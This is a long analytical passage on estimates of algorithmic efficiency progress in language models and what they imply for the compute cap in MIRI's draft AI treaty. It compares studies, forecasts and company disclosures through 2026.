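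Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China, the council's first members, would each have a veto, so either could restore the old cap by withholding approval. If the treaty itself contained a schedule of reductions, the cap would keep falling during a deadlock.

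The longest delay may come before the treaty takes effect. MIRI wrote its draft in late 2025 and imagined it entering into force one to two years later. It chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP partly as "a buffer against algorithmic progress". DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the buffer is threefold. It lasts one year at g = 3, under six months at g = 10 and about three months at g = 60.

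If negotiators kept the figure of 10^24, the strongest permitted model on the day the treaty took effect would match one trained with the following amounts of compute using late-2025 methods:

| g | In force after one year | In force after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 60 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

By December 2026 the first of those two years had passed. MIRI mentions the threefold rate but adds that the trend appears much faster in more recent data. If g = 10 and the delay is two years, negotiators would have to lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold, to give it the effect that 10^24 FLOP had when MIRI wrote the draft.

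MIRI expects negotiators to revise its numbers. Negotiators could avoid the problem by writing the cap as a formula with a base date, such as 10^24 FLOP in November 2025, divided by g for each year since then. The draft has no such schedule and relies instead on banning research that improves efficiency. If the ban worked, it would bring g close to 1 once the treaty was in force, but it would not offset progress made before then.

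### How much time a starting margin buys

If the cap starts a factor of M below the compute needed for the target and governments never change it, efficiency gains use up the margin in:

ln M / ln g years

A hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.0 years at g = 10 and 1.1 years at g = 60. These figures match the last column of the first table, because a fall from 10^24 to 10^22 is also hundredfold. Each further factor of ten in the margin adds only 2.1 years at g = 3, one year at g = 10 and about seven months at g = 60.

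A fixed cap needs an absurdly large margin to hold for long periods. MIRI thinks a halt might have to last decades. At g = 3, a cap meant to last 20 years would need a margin of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. If the target took 10^26 FLOP today, the cap would have to start at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in half a minute.

Lowering the cap too slowly is still much better than leaving it fixed. If efficiency improves by a factor of g a year and the cap falls by a factor of d, a margin of M lasts ln M / ln(g/d) years. At g = 10, a hundredfold margin lasts 3.8 years if the cap falls threefold a year, compared with two years if it doesn't fall at all. If the cap falls as fast as efficiency improves, efficiency gains don't use up the margin, so it can absorb other mistakes. Suppose governments lower the cap tenfold a year, but efficiency actually improves twentyfold, their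 figures are six months old and they don't notice the error for two years. The cap will then be too high by a factor of 20^0.5 × 2², or about 18, which a hundredfold margin would cover but a tenfold one wouldn't.

### One rate for every year, scale and task

All of this arithmetic uses a single constant g, which is a simplification.

Progress can be uneven. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These figures don't give g directly, because loss also falls when a company trains with more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation: OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, and then saw the gains from two years of research all at once. If so, a cap that had kept falling at the long-run rate could have been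 about right after the jump. But if governments had slowed the decline because they saw little progress in the earlier years, the cap would have been too high.

Sudden jumps in efficiency may add to the usual progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of progress at g = 3. They warn that the next such innovation could arrive with little notice.

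Efficiency gains can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single factor with a function f(C), where a run of C/f(C) FLOP with the new method matches a run of C FLOP with the old one. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A rate measured on the largest runs may therefore be too high for a cap set far below them.

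The cap might also change g. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the speed of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, so restricting compute could slow that progress.

Finally, g may differ between levels of capability and between tasks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a separate rate to each level of a capability index and finds rates from 2× to about 30,000× a year. Each rate is estimated from eight or fewer models, so much of the spread is probably noise. But if the compute needed for a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, falls faster than average, a cap lowered at the average rate will eventually permit models with that ability.

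## How fast has the compute needed for a given capability been falling?

Most estimates for language models put the efficiency rate between 3 and 20, meaning that developers need 3 to 20 times less compute each year to reach the same capability. None of them is precise. Anson Ho collected the available estimates for pretraining in an article for Epoch AI, and their error bars together span 1.1× to 300× a year.

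Almost all of these estimates describe catch-up progress. To make one, a researcher needs to know when each of a set of existing models came out, how much compute its training took, and how capable it is. The datasets are small because companies often keep the compute secret and models reach near-perfect scores on most tests within a few years.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The simplest method starts with a capability level, such as a certain score on an index. Of the models that reached this level, the researcher keeps only those that took less compute to train than every earlier one. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against release date. If the line shows compute falling by a factor of ten a year, g is 10 at that level.

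Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba as a sanity check on a larger analysis. Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, has about 73 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 73 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in late April 2025, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion of them for any one token, and only those count towards the compute. Training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. When it reasons before answering, it does at least as well as the older model on most tests, with about an eleventh of the training compute.

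The two releases were a little over seven months apart, or 0.61 years, so the yearly rate g is 11^(1/0.61), or about 50. If they had been a full year apart, the same elevenfold saving would have given g = 11. A rate calculated from a short interval therefore depends heavily on the release dates, which companies choose for many reasons.

### Fitting a formula to all the models

The other method also uses models that were never the cheapest at their level. The researcher assumes a formula that connects capability with compute and time, then finds the numbers that fit the data best. A simple version is:

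capability = a + b × log10(training compute) + c × years

Here b is how many points a model gains from ten times the compute, and c is how many points models gain each year at unchanged compute. Without better algorithms and data, a developer would need 10^(c/b) times the compute to gain those c points, so g = 10^(c/b). If b is 15 and c is 12, g is 10^0.8, or about 6. If b is really 10, g is about 16. Estimating b is hard because newer models have usually had both more compute and better methods, which makes the two effects difficult to separate.

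A formula like this can also compare models that differ in capability. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b took about the same compute to train, five years apart. Ho uses the rise in MMLU scores with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimate implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell by 2–5× a year.

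### Threefold a year, from 2012 to 2023

For a while the usual figure was a 3× fall per year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues gathered more than 200 perplexity results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. The results were for two standard collections of text, from Wikipedia and the Wall Street Journal. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which each year has the same effect as multiplying a model's parameters and training data by a constant factor.

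"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor (g) of 2.8 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate is one of the tighter ones and covers more than a decade, but its data stop before reasoning models existed, and perplexity only reflects pretraining.

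In 2025 *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill and two co-authors, also put the rate at about 3×.

### Higher estimates from capability indices

Researchers who scored newer models on capability tests mostly got higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also co-wrote, estimated about 6× a year with its main method, and about 10× and 20× with other methods.

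Scher's larger analysis, from 2025, went higher still. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, keeping only the models whose figures Epoch considers confident or likely, and took capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests. The models came out between March 2023 and September 2025. For every fifth point on the index, Scher drew a line through the successively cheaper models that had reached it:

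| Index score reached | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× |

The median of these rates is 16×. Scher also averaged their logarithms, giving more weight to the levels that seemed more trustworthy. The last three levels, where each line joins two models released less than two months apart, got no weight. This average is 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×.

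The 60× average depends heavily on the 30,000× row. Without that row, and with the other weights unchanged, the average falls to about 25×. The median is the better summary of this table because it hardly depends on any single row.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar complaint in the discussion under Scher's post. He thought a method whose results range from 2× to 30,000× was plainly unreliable. He added that including xAI's Grok 4 would give a rate above 10^16× a year for one capability level. *A Rosetta Stone* had discounted its own line-drawing analysis for having too little data, but Scher found that reason unconvincing because the analysis used more models than the paper's main one. Shah replied that, however many models it used, the problem was that the results varied widely and were sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much.

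Shah also suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average dropped to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and Shah conceded the point. Using only models released since July 2024, whose scores were mostly measured by Artificial Analysis itself, gave a median of about 17× and an average of about 70×.

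Shah and Scher ended up fairly close. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress and found 16× to 26× reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, as a rate for matching test scores. Scher was also cautious about the 60× figure and, after weighing it against earlier research, expected about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

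Scher offered to bet on this, but Shah didn't think a bet was worth the time and gave a forecast instead. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The proposed bet and the forecast were about the least compute that anyone would have used to train a model scoring at least 65 by 29 September 2026.

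| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13× |

Shah's interval corresponds to rates between about 4× and 63×. Shah added that the forecast was for a test score and that the underlying progress would be slower than the score suggested.

It is hard to say whose forecast was closer. Someone would need to know how much compute the winning model, probably a small one, took to train, including post-training. They would also need its score on the tests that made up the index in 2025, because a 65 on a later version could mean something quite different. The forecasts still show what the two expected. Although they disagreed about how far to trust Scher's method, a treaty body that followed one of their central forecasts would have divided its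 cap by 20 or by 13.

### Retraining old recipes

Another way to measure efficiency is to train new models with old methods. This avoids guessing how much compute other people used, but it is expensive, so the models are tiny.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and data, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because the models had learned from different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests.

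Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or only 1.9× a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also relied on small training runs, from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, but extended the results to much larger models. It estimates that at 10^23 FLOP, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.23 a year. Ho, who takes the paper seriously, calls this "heroically extrapolating", since the largest experiments used only a hundred-thousandth of that compute. The estimate also leaves out gains from better data and post-training.

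Neither experiment rules out a rate of 10× for real models. Patel and Han trained their models with a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's cap, used only public data and did no post-training. They also think careful data filtering helps small models more than big ones, which would make the true rate for big models lower. They argue that better model designs helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, because they stopped the runs from breaking down or running out of memory. That benefit is of little use to a developer who has to stay under a low cap.

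### Tenfold a year, give or take

Ho reviewed most of this evidence in early 2026 and wrote in the article for Epoch AI that it "looks pretty shoddy". Ho's best guess was still that the training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls by about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That guess was apt to change from day to day.

One reason to trust the general size of the figure is that quite different methods all give several-fold gains. These gains also fit what AI companies have reported about image recognition, and what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said about progress in general. One reason for doubt is that, at 10× a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are fairly similar. At 3× a year, it would have improved about 700-fold.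 Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale could explain much of the larger figure, but isn't sure that the numbers add up.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly factor g |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity of models from 2012–2023 | 2.8 (95% interval 1.8–5.3) |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | Published models | 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, 2025 | Scores on the Epoch index | 6; other methods 10 and 20 |
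| Scher, 2025 | Scores on the Artificial Analysis index, 2023–2025 | Median 16, weighted average 57; own view 20 (80% interval 2–200) |
| *On the Origin*, 2025 | Small experiments, algorithms only | 2.2 |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, pretraining only | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI (Ho), 2026 | Review of the other evidence | 10 (80% interval 2–50) |

These estimates measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. The low ones leave out post-training, and the high ones rely on test scores, which are the easiest thing for a developer to improve on purpose. For a cap meant to limit what finished models can do, 3× looks more like a lower bound than a central estimate.

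### OpenAI's loss figures for 2022–2026

All of the model data above predate 2026, and the trend seems to have changed since. The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 were nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but fell a long way starting with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, got their figure of a sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines to these losses and putting the break between them in February 2026. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

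The factor of seven is uncertain because the later trend line covers less than a year. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR says that loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, depending on how the trend is fitted. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who cites Ord in Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

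If the break is real, it may reflect changes at OpenAI more than in the field. gw thinks the delayed arrival of two years of research explains it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the curve bends in March. Five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the research it had saved up, and then scale up in a few overlapping steps with chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

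Anthropic's figures give this reading some support. After Anthropic published its losses in December, METR added that these also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been rather flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That pattern is what one would expect if OpenAI had been catching up on a backlog, but a backlog doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster.

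### Why a faster fall in loss doesn't give g

Loss depends on effective compute, and OpenAI published the losses without saying how much compute it used to train each model. The drop in loss could therefore come from better methods or from bigger training runs, and only better methods require a cap to fall.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose, as Kaplan and colleagues found for early language models in 2020, that ten times the effective compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a year's fall of 0.156, the rate since the break, brings it to 0.744, which would take about 45 times the effective compute. The efficiency rate then depends on how much bigger OpenAI's training runs became over the year:

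| Growth in training compute over the year | Implied g |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| 3× | 15 |
| 10× | 4.5 |
| 45× | 1 |

Every central estimate from the earlier studies falls within the range of this table, except Scher's weighted average of 57. The 45 is also doubtful, because the 2020 result came from different text and much smaller models. If ten times the compute cut OpenAI's loss by a fifth, the same drop would take only about seven times the effective compute.

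If loss falls seven times as fast, which is METR's factor, the yearly growth factor g rises to about its seventh power rather than to seven times its value, because small changes in loss are roughly proportional to the logarithm of effective compute. A g of 3 would become 3^7, or about 2,200. That is hardly believable, so bigger training runs or a backlog of research probably account for much of the drop in loss.

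A flat loss curve can mislead just as badly. GPT-4o has almost the same loss as GPT-4. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o with a third of the compute, efficiency tripled between the two models, but the loss curve doesn't show it. A treaty body that lowered its compute cap more slowly because loss had stopped falling could miss years of efficiency gains.

A treaty body would need a pair of models with equal loss and known compute. OpenAI seems to have such pairs. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If OpenAI disclosed the compute for both, dividing GPT-4.5's figure by GPT-5.5's would give the efficiency gain in OpenAI's pretraining, as with the two Qwen models. Under a treaty, inspectors could require those figures.

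### Why capability indices show no break in 2026

Neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026. If models were suddenly getting much better then, their test scores should have risen faster.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation on 5 December 2026. As Techkoll reports it, they think models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. A model that gets better at using a long chain of reasoning can score higher on tests even if its loss barely changes. The balance of these two strengths has varied across OpenAI's models over the years, and both indices let models write a great deal before answering. So OpenAI's scores could have risen through better reasoning while loss was flat, and then through better prediction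 when loss fell, without a visible change in the trend.

This is only a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less than its research reports. Still, the hypothesis fits the earlier record well. The best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI links the faster rise to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow 40% faster around October of that year.

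The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) breaks the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began that year and is still running. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast. nostalgebraist suggests this could be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic about a year later, rather than a new acceleration. On this view, each company sped up once, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace.

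A one-off shift raises capability for a given amount of compute and then leaves the yearly rate roughly where it was, so the treaty body would need to make one extra cut to the cap. A lasting acceleration would require every later cut to be bigger. Test scores alone can't show which happened, because the companies were also using more compute for post-training at the time.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its compute

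Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. Outsiders' estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. The disclosure gives a little information about the missing quantity. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

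Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same points on social media the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that training compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, had written in November that a very large part of the recent acceleration appeared to come from greater compute efficiency.

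These statements are some of the best evidence on frontier progress, since most published estimates cover only catching up to the frontier. They point towards a high rate, because at least at one leading company, capability has grown a lot since 2024 while many training runs have stayed below the top of the range that Heim and Koessler gave for that year's frontier.

But they don't yield a value for g. "Under 10^26" is only an upper bound, and a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP would imply very different progress from one that took 10^25. Anthropic also didn't say which models fall below it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that several of the Opus models fall below it and that Fable, the strongest model, does not.

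Kaplan's remark about outsiders' estimates also bears on the published rates. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the error cancels when they compare two models, but if they overestimate newer models by more, g comes out too low. Suppose a new model took 10^25 FLOP to match an old one that took 10^26. If outsiders think the new model took 3 × 10^25, they will calculate about a threefold gain when the true gain is tenfold. Scher's analysis should be less affected, since it excluded models whose compute was largely guesswork, but this also excluded some of the most efficient developers.

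McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much is a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic earlier supported 10^26 FLOP as the starting point for regulation in California. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for rules on large developers, because capable models can fall below the higher threshold. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

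## Why do the estimates differ, and which of them should set the cap?

Part of the gap between yearly factors of 2 and 60 comes from errors. The rest comes from researchers measuring different things. For example, some tested a new training recipe on a tiny model, some tested a small model that had learned from a bigger one, and others used test scores from a whole industry. A treaty body can correct for the errors, but it has to choose which of these measurements to use, and that choice depends on what the cap is for.

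### Noisy compute figures and wasteful models

Drawing a line through the models that reached each level with the least compute tends to overstate g, because some of them seem to have used so little only because someone underestimated their compute. As more models reach a level, a large underestimate becomes more likely, so the line would slope downwards even if methods had not improved. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few wrong entries in Epoch AI's database.

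A wasteful model at the start of a line has the same effect. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scored above 45 and seems to have used far less compute, although nobody's methods had improved that much in a week.

Shah objected that a few models like Grok 3 were producing the high rates. Scher replied by removing one model at a time and refitting the trend lines. Whichever model he removed, the rate stayed between 14× and 26× for a score of 30 and between 8× and 13× for a score of 15. For a score of 10, which had only three models on the line, the rate ranged from 1.2× to ten million×. So the high rates don't depend on one inefficient model, but the estimates for some scores are almost uninformative.

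Companies that keep their compute secret are mostly missing from the data, which could bias the rate either way. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would make that line less steep. If the missing companies also trained the later models that used the least compute, including those models would make the line steeper. Shah expected the second effect to be more common.

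The choice of level matters in other fields too. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how fast the compute needed for image recognition fell at different levels of accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the compute halved every 7.7 months, or about threefold a year. At 88%, close to the best result at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold a year. Few models have reached the highest levels, and those few were released close together, so a small difference between them produces a very high yearly rate. A treaty body would do better to use levels that many models have reached over several years.

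### Training towards the tests

Training towards the tests also makes g look too high, and comparing different tests gives some idea of how much.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, improvements shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.4-fold a year. On hard mathematics problems, the cut was 11-fold. The researchers suspect that some developers had focused on mathematics.

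Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a sharper contrast. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to work out the best score that models reached with a given amount of pretraining compute. Then they checked whether limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones. The limits held almost exactly on four of six tests, but in mathematics the limit kept rising.

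If the compute needed for every ability fell tenfold a year, the limits on those four tests should have moved too. But a test on which models already score near the maximum would also look stable, so the result doesn't show that progress stopped. Ho thinks training towards tests justifies only a slight discount, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Developers who differ at the same date

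The 2024 estimate of threefold progress, by Ho and colleagues, comes from fitting a formula to all the models. The formula makes efficiency depend only on the date, which implies that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, observes that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI. Developers also decide how much data and compute to use once they know how good their methods are, so a formula can easily credit better methods with gains that came from more data and compute, or the reverse.

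The bias can go in either direction. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data. It then overestimates the value of extra data, so a year of progress looks equivalent to a smaller increase in data than it really is, and g comes out too low. If developers with better methods use less data, g comes out too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

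Controlled experiments give some reason to suspect the second case. In them, the exponent that describes how loss falls with extra data is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper's fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means that the paper overstates the logarithm of g by a factor of nine, so a g of 2.8 would shrink to 2.8^(1/9), or about 1.1. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the size of the models in their dataset. Experiments in which researchers retrain models using old recipes don't have this bias, and they give rates well above 1.1.

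Developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did at the same date, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's lead may partly reflect its small Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic data (text generated by other models). Even within one company and period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

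A cap has to stop the most efficient developer, not the average one, so it should start at a lower level of compute. It has to fall faster only if the most efficient developers are also improving faster than the others.

### Better data

The best argument Ho knows for crediting most of the efficiency gain to better data comes from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, although their designs are practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages with little filtering, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which Millidge compares to years of preparation for an exam.

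Millidge offered this as an impression from experience and suggested testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han later ran that test and found that improvements in data contributed much more than improvements in models. The rate of 1.9× a year comes from multiplying the two gains. But when they compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, the gain was only 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two kinds of improvement evidently overlap, and 1.57× is the better figure because it comes from comparing whole training runs and doesn't assume that the gains multiply.

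Estimates that hold the training data fixed or measure loss on a fixed text leave out most of this, so they understate g for a cap on what models can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives one such estimate.

It is harder to say whether data will keep improving. Patel and Han point out that most of the collections they tested are selections from the same web crawl, and filtering a fixed stock can't keep improving the data for ever. But companies can also pay experts to write new material. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have yearly revenue of around a billion dollars. A compute cap doesn't limit this spending, and gives companies a stronger reason for it.

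### Distillation and the missing teacher

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI reports that training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Someone who had neither model would have needed 103% of BERT's compute to produce DistilBERT, so the apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency depends on already having BERT.

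Leaving out the teacher's training compute can produce absurd figures. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from DeepSeek-R1. It scored 86% on a mathematics competition, just above the 85.7% of Qwen3-235B. According to the paper, Qwen3-235B took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train. That comparison must count only the student's final stage of training, in which it learned from the teacher. The student started out as Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, and 60,000 times that would be about 10^29 FLOP, far more than anyone has used to train a model. Pretraining the student and the teacher's base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in all, five times MIRI's cap.

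*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) finds that distillation saves compute compared with ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to an amount of compute that grows with the size of the student. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is better.

Researchers disagree about whether to count distilled models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left them out of its main analysis because the compute for their final training run doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher model. Scher kept them in because developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. Including distilled models overstates how fast the compute needed to train from scratch is falling, but excluding them understates how fast people can match an existing model. Public information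 often doesn't reveal which models are distilled, so even the estimates that exclude them probably contain some.

### Gains that grow with scale

The remaining reason the estimates differ, which could matter most for a low cap, is that some methods save a lot of compute in large training runs but little in small ones. If training runs grow every year, measured efficiency rises too, even if nobody invents a new method.

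Most of the evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and six co-authors. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before 2017. They trained both on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer, and recorded the loss. The 6.3-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP is how much more compute the LSTM needed than the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and the 26-fold gain at 3 × 10^16 FLOP is the same comparison at a loss of 4.4.

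The gap widens because the two networks follow different scaling laws. Each curve has the form:

loss = 1.9 + A × (training compute)^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A is a constant for each kind of network. The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If a developer gives the transformer ten times the compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much to reach the same loss. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. It would be around 90-fold at 10^18 FLOP and several thousand-fold at 10^23.

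A second change also helps mainly in large runs. In 2020 the standard advice was to spend extra compute mostly on making models bigger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. This change hardly matters in small runs but cuts the compute needed nearly tenfold at 10^24 FLOP. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested add little. When they undid four refinements made to the transformer since 2017, efficiency fell by about a third or less.

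Their rate of 2.23× a year comes from the combined gain from all the changes, which is 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. The two changes that depend on scale account for 89% of the logarithm of that gain. A November 2026 revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year.

These totals rely on extending the transformer's curve by five orders of magnitude and the LSTM's by more than six, since the largest LSTM runs took less than 10^17 FLOP. Ho objects that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large sizes, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. The revised paper reports that changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 36,000-fold. Over eleven years, those totals work out to 1.8× and 2.6× a year, so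 the yearly rate is less sensitive to this change than the total.

The more important result for a cap is that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline model. Suppose developers adopt a modern transformer and then discover nothing more, while their largest runs grow 4.2-fold a year, as they did historically. Efficiency then improves by 63% every year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

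### What is left when compute stays fixed

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes uses this result to argue that the familiar eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method used to estimate it. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and better data, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised training efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year.

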